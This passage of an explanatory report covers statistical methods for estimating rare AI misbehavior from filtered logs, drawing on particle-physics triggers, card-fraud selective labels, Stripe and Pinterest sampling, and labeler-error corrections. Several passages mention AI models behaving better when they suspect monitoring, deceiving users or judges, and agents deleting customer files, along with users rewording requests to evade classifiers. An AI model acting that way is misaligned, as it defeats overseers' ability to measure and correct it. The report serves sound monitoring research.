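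The real CMS triggers overlap far more than the simulated ones, so there is more room for improvement. Only about 18% of the collisions that the anomaly triggers select are unique to them. But nobody has yet shown that DECADE would deliver this improvement in a working trigger. CMS has used a similar correction in its search of recorded data, where one method adjusted its threshold to avoid flagging heavy pairs of jets merely for being rare.

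A developer should choose carefully which quantities to correct for. Existing physics triggers already keep most high-energy events, so DECADE can safely select fewer of them. But if no other trigger covers long agent runs, and serious misconduct is more common in them, giving every length the same share would waste effort on short chats.

### Where the comparison fails

Physicists can discard an interesting event because the LHC will produce more like it. They draw conclusions from large samples, and a single strange event usually proves nothing. For an AI developer, one record can be decisive. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the developer can't find out what happened to that customer by studying a similar incident elsewhere.

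Separate crossings are also nearly independent. Signals from one crossing can overlap with those from the next, but physicists understand this effect and correct for it. Interactions with an AI model are connected in many more ways, so an analyst who treated them as nearly independent would be too confident in the estimated rate.

Physicists can use the standard model, their well-tested theory of known particles, to simulate events in detail and estimate how many a trigger would miss. To calculate how often the eta meson decays into four muons, CMS simulated these decays to estimate what share it would have detected. It found that 5.0 in a billion eta mesons decay this way, with an uncertainty of a little over 1. Theory predicted about 4.0. Physicists can also simulate hypothetical particles to check whether their triggers would catch them.

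No theory predicts how often an AI model will deceive a user or what the deception will look like. Developers can replay old conversations or stage attacks, but OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking shows how inaccurate estimates from replays can be. Developers therefore depend much more on random samples of real use to find what the triggers miss.

Those samples raise a privacy problem that physicists don't have. CMS can keep zero-bias data indefinitely, and ATLAS publishes datasets that anyone may use, including the simulated events on which Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis tested DECADE. A random sample of conversations contains private information about people who did nothing to attract attention. A developer has to limit who can read it and how long it is kept, which also makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's statistics.

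Most importantly, collisions don't adapt to the trigger. CMS can publish its exact thresholds without affecting which collisions pass them. A trigger measured at 90% efficiency will stay close to that until the detector, the beam or the settings change. But people who misuse an AI model can test which requests get through and reword the rest, and a model that detects signs of monitoring may behave differently. So a classifier that catches 90% of attacks this month may catch far fewer next month, even if the developer changes nothing.

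## What has fraud detection learned from labeling only the cases it flags?

Unlike particle physicists, card-fraud teams deal with criminals who change their methods once a filter stops them. The teams also need a *label* for each payment, which is a verdict that it was fraudulent or genuine, but most payments get one late, by default, or not at all.

### Where the labels come from

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system with five layers of control. The first checks the PIN, the card's status and the balance within a few milliseconds. The second applies hand-written rules that refuse obvious frauds. The system authorizes the remaining payments, then compares each one with the cardholder's earlier purchases. The third layer, more hand-written rules, and the fourth, a trained classifier, give each of these payments a fraud score. A rule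 might assign 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after one on another continent. In the fifth layer, investigators call the cardholders about the highest-scoring payments and record each payment as fraudulent or genuine.

Investigators can check very few payments. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) used 21.8 million online payments that European cardholders made over 136 days in 2013 and 2014. Of about 160,000 payments a day, 304 were fraudulent, and the researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 payments a day.

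The labels for payments the system doesn't flag depend on the cardholders, who may take up to two months to notice a fraud and dispute it. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, the system records it as genuine. A fraud that both the system and the cardholder miss therefore becomes a training example of a genuine payment.

### Keeping quick and slow labels apart

The investigators' verdicts are recent but cover only payments that the classifier flagged, while the delayed labels cover all payments but may be out of date. In the 2015 experiments, a week of verdicts covered 700 payments, and the delayed labels covered about 2.6 million from 16 earlier days. A classifier trained on both together would therefore learn little from the verdicts.

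Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one classifier on the verdicts and another on the delayed labels, then averaged their fraud probabilities. They replayed past payments day by day, with each system choosing its own 100 alerts. The table shows the share of alerts that were fraudulent in the main dataset and a second one from 2014.

| Training data | 2013 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed labels only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
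| Both, pooled | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Investigators' verdicts only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Both, in separate classifiers | 69.7% | 65.7% |

In the 2013 data, a system that kept the labels separate found about 13 more frauds per 100 alerts than one that pooled them. The best system still caught only about 70 of the 304 daily frauds, or 23%, though a perfect system limited to 100 alerts a day could have caught only 33%.

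The 2018 paper extended the work to more than 75 million payments. It tested the systems under sudden change by joining payments from months that were far apart. Precision, measured by card, fell by 7.7% for the combined system and 12.5% for a classifier that used only delayed labels.

However, the classifier trained only on verdicts was by far the worst at ranking all payments by risk. It had learned to distinguish frauds from false alarms among suspicious payments, and had seen few ordinary ones. An AI developer's classifier trained only on reviewed flags is likely to have a similar weakness, so it may work well as the second stage of a cascade but badly as the first.

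### When the decision hides the outcome

A blocked payment never gets a label, because no cardholder will dispute a charge that didn't happen. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It arises when a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome needed to judge that decision. For example, a court learns whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if the judge grants bail. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, "verification bias", since 1983. It occurs when only the patients doctors choose to test get a definite diagnosis.

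In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) gives an example from consulting for a company that made very small loans. The company had repayment records only for loans that its human officers approved. It could use them to check whether an AI system would have been right to refuse one of those loans, but not whether it would have been right to approve a loan that an officer refused. The company could therefore measure the effect of lending to fewer people but not of lending to more.

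Missing outcomes can leave almost any conclusion open. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 loan applications made to LendingClub, an online lender, in 2012. The company issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted, and rejected the other 337,277 applications. If it had lent to every applicant, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2.2%, if all the rejected applicants had repaid, to 88.6%, if none had.

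Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, relies on some judges releasing more defendants than others. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, whose outcomes are known. The analyst removes those the model ranks as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, then compares how many of the remaining defendants fail to appear with how many of that judge's released defendants do. The method works only for models at least as strict as the lenient judges.

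D'Amour describes a 2025 method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that randomly assigns whether human decision-makers receive AI advice. The method can measure whether the advice improves their decisions without guessing the missing outcomes. For an AI that decides alone, it can give only upper and lower limits on performance. The gap between those limits depends on how many cases the humans refused but the AI would accept.

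### How retraining can hide a whole kind of fraud

Suppose a company monitors electronics and gift-card payments, with 100 frauds a week in each group. Investigators can check 100 payments a week. The first classifier happens to send them 80 electronics payments and 20 gift-card payments, and half of each are fraudulent. The company records every unchecked payment as genuine. Assume for now that customers never dispute a payment.

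The records now show 40 electronics frauds and 10 gift-card frauds. A classifier retrained on them gives electronics payments higher scores. Suppose electronics payments fill all 100 places the next week, and gift-card fraud has tripled by the third week.

| Week | Electronics frauds found | Gift-card frauds found | Precision | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 50% | 25% |
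| 2 | 50 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 50 of 100 | 0 of 300 | 50% | 12.5% |

The company finds 50 frauds every week at the same precision, so nothing seems to have changed. Recall measured from its own records is always 100%, because a payment can be recorded as fraudulent only if an investigator checked it. Retraining on the second week's records would make matters worse, because they contain 100 gift-card frauds labeled as genuine.

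Disputes would correct much of this error. If customers disputed half of the frauds that investigators missed in the first week, the records would eventually show 70 electronics frauds and 55 gift-card frauds. Those counts would justify having the classifier keep checking both.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model as far as possible from the right one, even if people don't react to the model. In the paper's example, every applicant would repay a loan, but the lender accepts only a group that makes up 10% of applicants. The model is simple and can only favor that group or treat everyone alike. It would treat everyone alike if trained on complete data, but retraining on accepted applicants alone makes it as confident as its settings allow that the other 90% would default.

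The same thing can happen inside an AI system that uses one component to decide which proposed actions another should carry out. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) warns that if the first component wrongly gives an action a low score, nobody sees how the action would have turned out, so the score is never corrected. It recommends giving every proposed action some chance of being carried out.

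### Letting some suspicious payments through

Stripe, an online payments company, encountered the problem when it retrained its fraud model. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018, Manapat describes a first model trained on 2013 payments that worked well in tests. A second model, built the same way a year later, did much worse in both tests and live use. The first model had blocked many of the frauds that the second needed to learn from. Fraudsters also adapt, but Manapat says this did not explain so large a drop.

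Stripe solved this by letting a small random share of suspicious payments through and checking which were fraudulent. In Manapat's invented example, a company handles a million payments and normally blocks the 100,000 with scores above 50. It lets 5% of those through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 are fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 suspicious ones, so the company estimates that 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds had scores below 50, so the model identifies an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%.

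If the company made no exceptions, it would see only the 10,000 low-scoring frauds, and fraud would seem to make up 1.1% of payments instead of 9%. If it let the 5,000 payments through but didn't apply the weights, it would calculate a recall of 29%. It should also use the weights when training the next model.

In this example, the company allows 4,000 frauds to get its estimate. A risk team might set a budget for such losses, and Manapat mentions $10,000 a month. If the average fraud cost $100, that budget would cover about 100 observed frauds. With equal weights, 100 frauds are enough to estimate the number of blocked frauds with a standard error of about 10%.

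A company can use the budget more efficiently by letting through more payments with scores just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. But a payment that had a one-in-10,000 chance of getting through counts as 10,000 payments, so Stripe's estimates of precision and recall over the previous 90 days jumped whenever such a payment entered or left that period. Raising the smallest probabilities would make the estimates steadier but let through more obvious fraud.

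For each payment, Stripe records the model's score and original decision, the probability of letting the payment through, and the action taken. It can use these records to test any number of models or thresholds, including ones it has never deployed. The random draw that decides whether to let a payment through should apply to a whole checkout session, because a fraudster may try the same card ten times. An AI developer has the same reason to sample whole conversations.

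Weights are less useful when the selection isn't random. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried giving less weight to payments that were more likely to be selected, but the classifier they had trained on verdicts then performed worse. They explain that the most suspicious payments were the most likely to be selected, so the correction reduced the influence of the frauds that mattered most. A similar correction helped when they chose the training payments at random from those above €500, because selection then depended only on the amount. In the alert system, a payment ranked well below the top 100 has no chance of being checked, and we can't learn what a check would have found by reweighting the payments that were checked.

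### Checking payments that look safe

Investigators could also check some payments that the classifier scores as low-risk. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues reject this as unacceptable, and write in their 2018 paper that investigators would ignore such requests. By their figures, the checks would rarely find fraud. If the best system's alerts include 70 of the 304 daily frauds, the other 234 are spread among nearly 160,000 payments, or about one in 680. Investigators who used 10 of their 100 daily checks on random low-scoring payments would find one of these frauds every 68 days. They would miss about seven frauds a day if the 10 alerts they skipped were as precise as the average alert, though the lowest-ranked alerts are probably less precise.

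*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) treats investigators' checks as active learning, in which a system chooses cases partly for what their labels can teach it. Checking payments with middling scores would find more frauds than checking at random, but it would miss any kind of fraud that the classifier scores very low. A company therefore needs at least a few purely random checks.

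### Guessing what rejected applicants would have done

Lenders often try to fill the gap without making extra loans. They use *reject inference*, which estimates how rejected applicants would have repaid from the records of accepted ones. The simplest version assumes that accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded details would repay equally often. That assumption can fail if a loan officer refused someone for a good reason that nobody wrote down. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Crook and Banasik, who tested the assumption behind such corrections and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

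The inference can also become circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a model trained on approved Malaysian business borrowers and then applied to 264 rejected applicants. The model rated 256 of them (97%) as high risk, which the paper presents as evidence that the rejections were well founded. The ratings show that the rejected applicants had features associated with default among approved borrowers. But none of them received a loan, so nobody can check whether the model was right.

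A more sophisticated correction needs a *shadow variable*, which predicts repayment but had no separate influence on the lender's decision. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalyzed a published credit-scoring study and a much larger dataset and found no usable shadow variable in either. Lenders try to use everything they know that predicts repayment, so any good candidate has probably affected the decision. An AI developer could create a shadow variable by leaving a useful signal out of its trigger, but the trigger would then miss more of the behaviors it is meant to catch.

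Valdrighi and colleagues assume only that each rejected applicant's chance of repayment lies within a known range, instead of guessing a single outcome, and train the model against the worst case in that range. In lending simulations, the results were close to those from training on complete labels. But someone has to supply the range, and if nothing is known about rejected applicants, it runs from 0% to 100% and the worst-case guarantee is weak.

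Even the recorded details may not be comparable. In the LendingClub data, the amount on an issued loan can be lower than the applicant requested, while a rejected application shows the full request. An AI developer who keeps full text for flagged interactions and summaries for the rest would have a similar problem, because a classifier trained on both might learn to recognize the format instead of the behavior.

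### What carries over to AI logs

A developer who keeps only flagged interactions is in the lender's position. The developer can use the records to work out what a stricter trigger would flag, since those cases are a subset of the log, but not what a looser one would catch. A baseline sample serves the same purpose as the suspicious payments that Stripe lets through, but collecting it doesn't expose anyone to fraud. It does require storage and review, and it reduces users' privacy.

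AI developers can also have a reviewer judge a blocked response without sending it to the user if the text already exists, whereas a blocked payment has no outcome to examine. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* uses a similar opportunity in cryptocurrency trading, where a token's price keeps changing after a program declines to buy it. Developers can therefore have people read a random sample of blocked responses instead of releasing a random sample to users. Reading them won't show what the user would have done with the answer, or what an agent would have done after a blocked action.

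Letting outputs through to learn from them is reasonable only when the possible harm is small. If a developer blocked the 500,000 interactions flagged each day in the earlier example but let one in 10,000 through, users would receive 50 suspect responses a day. That might be acceptable for mild rudeness, but not for instructions for making a biological weapon. A company can budget for fraud because each case usually costs no more than the payment, but the damage from a weapon has no such limit.

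*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests training a model on experts' decisions in place of the missing outcomes when experts consistently make the same decision about a kind of case and their agreement seems to come from expertise. For extremely dangerous requests, this is much better than experimenting on the public, but the model would also learn any mistakes the experts share.

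The rule that an undisputed payment is genuine transfers badly to AI model behavior. Cardholders can recognize a charge they didn't make, and they have a financial reason to report it. A user who receives a convincing false answer may never find out. In the earlier invented example, only one event in 1,000 led to a complaint. Labeling every unreviewed interaction as harmless would be right nearly all the time because the behavior is so rare, but the wrong labels would be concentrated in the cases the trigger misses. Retraining the trigger on those labels could make it even less likely to catch such cases.

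Random checks also find far fewer events in AI logs than in payments. Stripe's *How we built it* puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000, which is a thousand times the rate of a one-in-a-million behavior. A strong model can review many more interactions than investigators can check by phoning cardholders, so a developer can use a much larger sample. But a cardholder usually knows whether a payment was genuine, while a deceptive answer that fooled the user may also fool the model judging it.

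## How does filtering distort incident statistics, and how far can it be corrected?

Suppose a model causes 1,000 incidents a month and the developer's trigger catches 600 of them. The developer then raises the trigger's recall from 60% to 80%. The next month's log shows 800 incidents, an increase of a third, although the true number hasn't changed. If the developer had also cut the true number to 750, the better trigger would have caught 600, and the unchanged count would have hidden the improvement.

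The trigger also distorts the mix of incidents. Suppose half of the 1,000 incidents are blatant and half are subtle, and the trigger catches 90% of the blatant ones and 30% of the subtle ones. The log then contains 450 blatant incidents and 150 subtle ones. If the new trigger catches 70% of the subtle ones, recorded subtle incidents rise from 150 to 350, and the model appears to have become much better at hiding its misconduct even though its behavior hasn't changed.

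Siems and Münnich (2026), in *From case counts to probability sampling*, note that reported COVID-19 cases often understated true infections by a factor of five to ten. In their simulated epidemic, case counts depended on who got tested as well as who was infected, and the reports alone didn't contain enough information to correct the bias. They consider case reports adequate for diseases such as measles and Ebola, whose symptoms reliably send people to a doctor. Similarly, users are more likely to report an agent that deletes a customer's database than a convincing false answer, which they may not notice.

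Running the old and new triggers side by side for a month would show the developer how much of the increase came from the change. On the same traffic, the old trigger would find 600 incidents and the new one 800. But this comparison can't show how many incidents both triggers missed. For that, the developer needs records that the system kept whether or not a trigger fired.

### Weighting each event by its chance of being kept

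A developer who knew that the trigger's recall was 60% could divide the 600 flagged events by 0.6 and get the right total, 1,000. The 60% is the share of all events that the trigger flags, not each event's chance of entering the log. If the trigger ran on the same traffic again, it would normally flag the same 600 events and miss the same 400. Those 400 have an inclusion probability of zero under the trigger alone, but a baseline sample gives them a small, known chance of being logged.

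*Inverse-probability weighting* counts each kept event as 1/π events, where π is the event's inclusion probability. Each event has a chance π of adding 1/π to the total and otherwise adds nothing, so on average it adds π × 1/π = 1. The estimated total is therefore correct on average, even if π varies greatly between events. This works even if the trigger is inaccurate, but the developer has to know π.

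Correcting for filtering introduces random error. If the system keeps an event with probability π, the variance of that event's contribution is (1 − π)/π. An event that the system always keeps adds no variance, while one that it keeps with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds 9,999. If the system draws interactions independently, the total variance is the sum of these variances.

Suppose a system handles 100 million interactions in a day, including 1,000 true events. The trigger flags 100,000 interactions, including 600 of the events, and the system keeps all 100,000. It also keeps a random 1 in 10,000 of the rest, or about 10,000 records. If each of these sampled records is weighted by 10,000, the 400 missed events contribute 400 to the estimated event count on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased, but its standard deviation is √(400 × 9,999), or about 2,000.

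The estimate is too noisy to be useful for a single day. On 96% of days the random sample contains none of the 400 missed events, and the estimate is 600. On nearly all the other days it contains one, which counts as 10,000, and the estimate is 10,600. If conditions stayed the same, the developer could average the daily estimates over a year and reduce the standard deviation to about 105.

### Keeping suspicious interactions at a higher rate

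The developer can get a much more precise estimate with a classifier that scores every interaction. Suppose a million unflagged interactions have mid-range scores, and this band contains 350 of the 400 missed events. If the system keeps 1 in 100 interactions from the band, it stores about 10,000 more records, and the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 2,000 to about 730. Using the same storage to double the sampling rate for all unflagged interactions would reduce it only to about 1,410.

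| Share kept from the middle band | Share kept from the other unflagged interactions | Unflagged records kept | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 20,000 | 1,410 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 730 |
| 1 in 240 | 1 in 6,300 | 20,000 | 630 |
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 710 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 109,000 | 290 |

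Keeping the whole band would take a million records and barely reduce the variance. Once the system keeps 1 in 100 records in the band, the 50 events with low scores account for 94% of the remaining variance, so the developer gains far more by raising the lowest sampling rate.

For a fixed number of records, the best keeping rate for each group is proportional to the square root of the behavior's prevalence in that group. The behavior is about 700 times as common in the band as among low-scoring interactions, so the band's ideal keeping rate is about 26 times as high, not 100 times. The fourth row of the table uses this split.

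In practice, the developer doesn't know each group's prevalence in advance, and learning it would take many labels, as Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) note in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. Their method, developed at Amazon, divides the data into groups, gives each group labels in proportion to its size, and samples suspicious cases more often within each group. They tested it on estimating how often classifiers make mistakes. With 100 labels on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, its mean squared error was about a ninth of random sampling's.

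When scores are poor, choosing cases by score alone can do worse than random sampling. This happened by a small margin on a breast cancer dataset, and adding the groups corrected it. On another set of digits, however, the groups made score-based sampling less efficient. The error rates in these tests ranged from about 0.4% to 19%, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the method would work for a one-in-a-million behavior.

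### Why a keeping probability of zero cannot be corrected

Now suppose the system deletes everything the trigger doesn't flag. The missed events have an inclusion probability of zero, so their weight, 1/0, is undefined and they add nothing to the estimate. A day with 400 missed events and a day with 4 million would leave identical logs, so no calculation on the logs could distinguish the two days. The developer would know only that the true total was between 600 and 99.9 million. Lenders have the same problem with rejected applicants, because they never see whether those applicants would have repaid.

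A developer can easily give some conversations zero chance of being kept by accident. The developer might sample only conversations that score above 0.01, to avoid storing obviously harmless ones. The sampler might skip any file that the classifier fails to read, or run in only some of the company's data centers. Keeping a tiny random fraction of the excluded conversations in each case would make an unbiased estimate possible, though a very noisy one.

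### How Pinterest measures prevalence every day

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. The system estimates what share of each day's views went to content that broke a given policy, so a violating image raises the estimate more if it is viewed more often.

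The system gives each piece of content a sampling weight:

w = Cᵃ × (sᵇ + ε)

C is the number of views that day, and s is a risk score from the models Pinterest uses to enforce its policies. The exponents a and b control how strongly views and risk affect selection. Pinterest sets both to 1, so doubling the views doubles the weight. The small constant ε keeps the weight above zero however low the score. Content that has no score yet gets a substitute, such as the day's median, so new material can still enter the sample.

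Pinterest then uses *weighted reservoir sampling* to draw a sample from tens of millions of items without holding them all in memory. For each item, the system draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −ln(U)/w, where w is the item's weight. It keeps the items with the smallest results, up to the day's limit. Items with large weights tend to get small results, so they are more likely to be kept. The system also saves τ, the largest result in the sample, so that analysts can calculate each item's inclusion probability as approximately 1 − exp(−wτ).

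A language model reads each sampled item and decides whether it breaks the policy. The risk score affects only the item's chance of selection, not its label. To estimate prevalence, Pinterest can use the *Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator*, which divides one weighted total by another:

estimated prevalence = Σ(C × Y / p) ÷ Σ(C / p)

Here p is the item's weight divided by the total weight of all items, and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The top sum estimates views of violating content, and the bottom sum estimates all views. With Pinterest's settings, the views cancel out, and each sampled item counts in inverse proportion to its risk score. An item with a score of 0.01 counts about 50 times as much as one with a score of 0.5. The formula strictly applies only when an item can be drawn more than once, but Dobi and colleagues found that sampling with and without repeats gave similar estimates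 for large populations.

Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas at Pinterest, samples that used the risk score contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations as samples of the same size that used only views. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in each area. With samples this large, it can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. It keeps the actual prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

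Relying too heavily on the score can let a few low-scoring violations determine the whole estimate. Suppose each violation is weighted by 1/score^b, and one has a score of 0.1 while another has a score of 0.9. The first counts 9 times as much as the second if b is 1, and 6,561 times as much if b is 4. A common warning sign is a low *effective sample size*, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 99 records have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is only about 4.

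Dobi and colleagues tested different values of b on 300,000 simulated items, of which about 0.5% were violations, drawing 10,000 each time.

| Exponent on the risk score (b) | Effective sample size, as a share of draws | Width of the 95% interval, relative to b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.85 |
| 1 | 43% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1% | 2.9 |

With b set to 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was almost three times as wide as with b set to 1. Effective sample size isn't a complete guide either, since the interval was narrowest with b set to 2. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violations in each sample and recommends the smallest exponent that yields enough of them.

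When the researchers made the risk score less accurate, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, while its interval became 27% wider with moderate damage and 63% wider with severe damage. A plain count of flagged incidents would have fallen. When inclusion probabilities are known, a change in the classifier changes the estimate's precision but doesn't create a false trend.

An AI developer could use the same formula with C set to 1, since each interaction usually has one user. The main practical difference is that Pinterest can label an image that is still on its platform, whereas an AI developer has to keep the text of a conversation until it has drawn the sample.

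### What a small labeling error does to a rare rate

Weighting corrects for the system keeping some records more often than others, but it assumes that the kept records are labeled correctly. If a labeler has recall r and false-positive rate f, the measured prevalence is r × (true prevalence) + f × (1 − true prevalence).

Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, and the labeler has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The measured prevalence is then 0.19%, almost twice the true value, and about half of the measured positives are false. A recall of 50% would at most halve the estimate, but false positives can inflate it by a factor that grows without limit as the behavior becomes rarer. For a one-in-a-million behavior, the same error rates would make the measured prevalence about 1,000 times too high.

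*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that labeling errors make low rates look higher and high rates look lower. False positives and missed cases cancel when the true rate equals f/(1 − r + f), which is about 1% for this labeler. Most behaviors that matter for safety are much rarer than that, so such a labeler would overstate how common they are.

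Weighting magnifies the problem. In the example with 100 million interactions, the baseline sample held about 10,000 records. A labeler with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly mark about ten of them, and each would count as 10,000 events, raising the estimate from 1,000 to about 101,000.

The remedy in this case is quick, because someone can check ten records in a few minutes. When Pinterest's system reports a suspicious rise, the company reruns the labeling and sends policy experts the violations that most influence the estimate before accepting the change. Reviewers should decide before seeing the model's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used a language model to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalog, acknowledges that its labeling form showed reviewers the model's verdict, which drew them toward it.

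Human reviewers also make mistakes. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, the majority vote of three reviewers had a false-positive rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's. So a single trained reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of the harmless items in that test. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer borderline cases than the test did, but a developer still shouldn't treat one person's verdict as certain.

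### Correcting the total for known error rates

If checking every positive is impractical, the developer can correct the total instead. Rearranging the formula for measured prevalence gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, named after two researchers who published it in 1978:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa. Of the 225 women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 known infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%.

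Another 19 participants had refused the test, so the researchers also weighted those who took it to match the whole group in age, education, alcohol use and exchanging sex for cash. This raised the measured prevalence to 5.4% and the corrected figure to 2.5%. An AI developer can likewise weight the sampled records first and then correct the result for labeling errors.

The corrected HIV figure has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, mainly because the false-positive rate comes from only 32 people. Even a larger validation study can be too small when prevalence is low. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) reexamines an early antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, and concludes that it was inconclusive. In the survey, 50 of 3,330 people, or 1.5%, tested positive. The test had wrongly flagged 2 of 401 samples known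 to be negative, for an estimated false-positive rate of 0.5%. But the 95% interval for that rate extends to about 1.8%, so false positives alone could account for every positive result.

When the estimated false-positive rate is higher than the measured prevalence, the formula gives a negative prevalence. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) reports that this happens often and criticizes the common practice of treating the error rates as known exactly. In the study of recommended titles, one of the error rates for a movie catalog was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

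Lee and colleagues provide confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in the error rates. In one of their examples, about 200 human-labeled answers are enough for an interval narrower than ten percentage points. That may be acceptable for a benchmark score but is far too wide for estimating a prevalence of 0.1%. A developer would need three million confirmed harmless interactions with no false flags to show with 95% confidence that a labeler's false-positive rate is below one in a million. For behaviors that rare, checking the flagged interactions is much more practical than correcting the total.

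The correction also fails when the labeler's verdict is unrelated to the truth, because r then equals f and the denominator is zero. A labeler that never reports anything is equally uninformative. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check failed none of 100 test conversations, although human review found 23 separate defects. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't turn a measured rate of zero into a positive one, whatever error rates the developer assumes.

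In a later set of 220 conversations, the language model judging them noted suspected bugs in 125. The quality check ignored these notes because it failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a hard-coded rule. The test conversations were artificial and overrepresented difficult orders, so the defect rate may not apply to real customers. Whatever the mix of orders, though, the lack of failures reported by such a check doesn't show how common defects are.

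A labeler's error rates may also change from one AI model to another. Lee and colleagues show that a developer can reuse these rates on different data if the labeler's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right. Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when this assumption fails in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measuring a judge's quality by r − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B.

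Correcting both models' scores with the same grader error rates can reverse the result of a comparison. In Fiedler's biology test, one corrected estimate favored the worse model with high confidence. In a simulation with a large enough difference in judge quality, the correction made the comparison less accurate than the raw scores. A developer tracking misbehavior across releases should therefore measure the grader's error rates separately for each model, especially if the newer model's reasoning is less revealing, because the grader may then catch a smaller share of the misbehavior.

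Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the language model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the system can detect. People check a random part of the same weighted sample to estimate the error rates. Test cases chosen for convenience could give the wrong rates, since the model may make more mistakes on risky or widely viewed content.

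### Gaps that weighting cannot repair

Some traffic never enters the sampling system. For their ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues excluded traffic from opted-out users, business accounts, employees and programs calling the model directly, along with any conversation that had a file attached. They say their rates best represent the traffic that remained.

The possible error depends on how much traffic is missing and how much the behavior's rate differs there. Suppose a behavior occurs 10 times per 100,000 responses in the 70% of traffic that the developer can study. If it never occurs in the other 30%, the overall rate is 7 per 100,000. If it is ten times as common there, the overall rate is 37 per 100,000. Studying more of the covered traffic would make the estimate of 10 more precise but would not narrow this range.

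A developer could try to weight the covered traffic so that it resembles the excluded traffic, as Edwards and colleagues did for the women who refused an HIV test. That works only if people with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk in both groups. This is fairly plausible for two consumers asking for recipes, one of whom has opted out, but much less so for a business's agent with access to the company's servers, because ordinary chats don't involve such access.

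Changes in definitions can also create false trends. OpenAI changed some of its graders after publishing GPT-5's test results, so Williams and colleagues recalculated those results before comparing them with later models. Pinterest keeps versions of its policies and sometimes relabels old samples. A developer can relabel old samples only while the original text still exists, and no weight can convert a count under the old definition into a count under the new one.

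Finally, if a model behaves better when it suspects monitoring, even a perfect sample of monitored traffic will understate its misbehavior elsewhere. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test. It did so in 0.018% of real ChatGPT traffic, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of responses in two groups of alignment tests. They also found reasoning about oversight in general in 0.12% of real traffic and 62% to 76% of those tests.

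These results favor real logs over staged tests, since the model rarely expressed suspicion in ordinary use. But the method can't detect suspicion that the model doesn't write down. The risk is greatest if the model can tell which interactions the developer records, for example from a customer's name or an unusual software setup, because it might then behave well in those and badly in the rest. A secret random draw prevents the model from predicting which recorded interactions someone will read, but it can't provide evidence about unrecorded ones.

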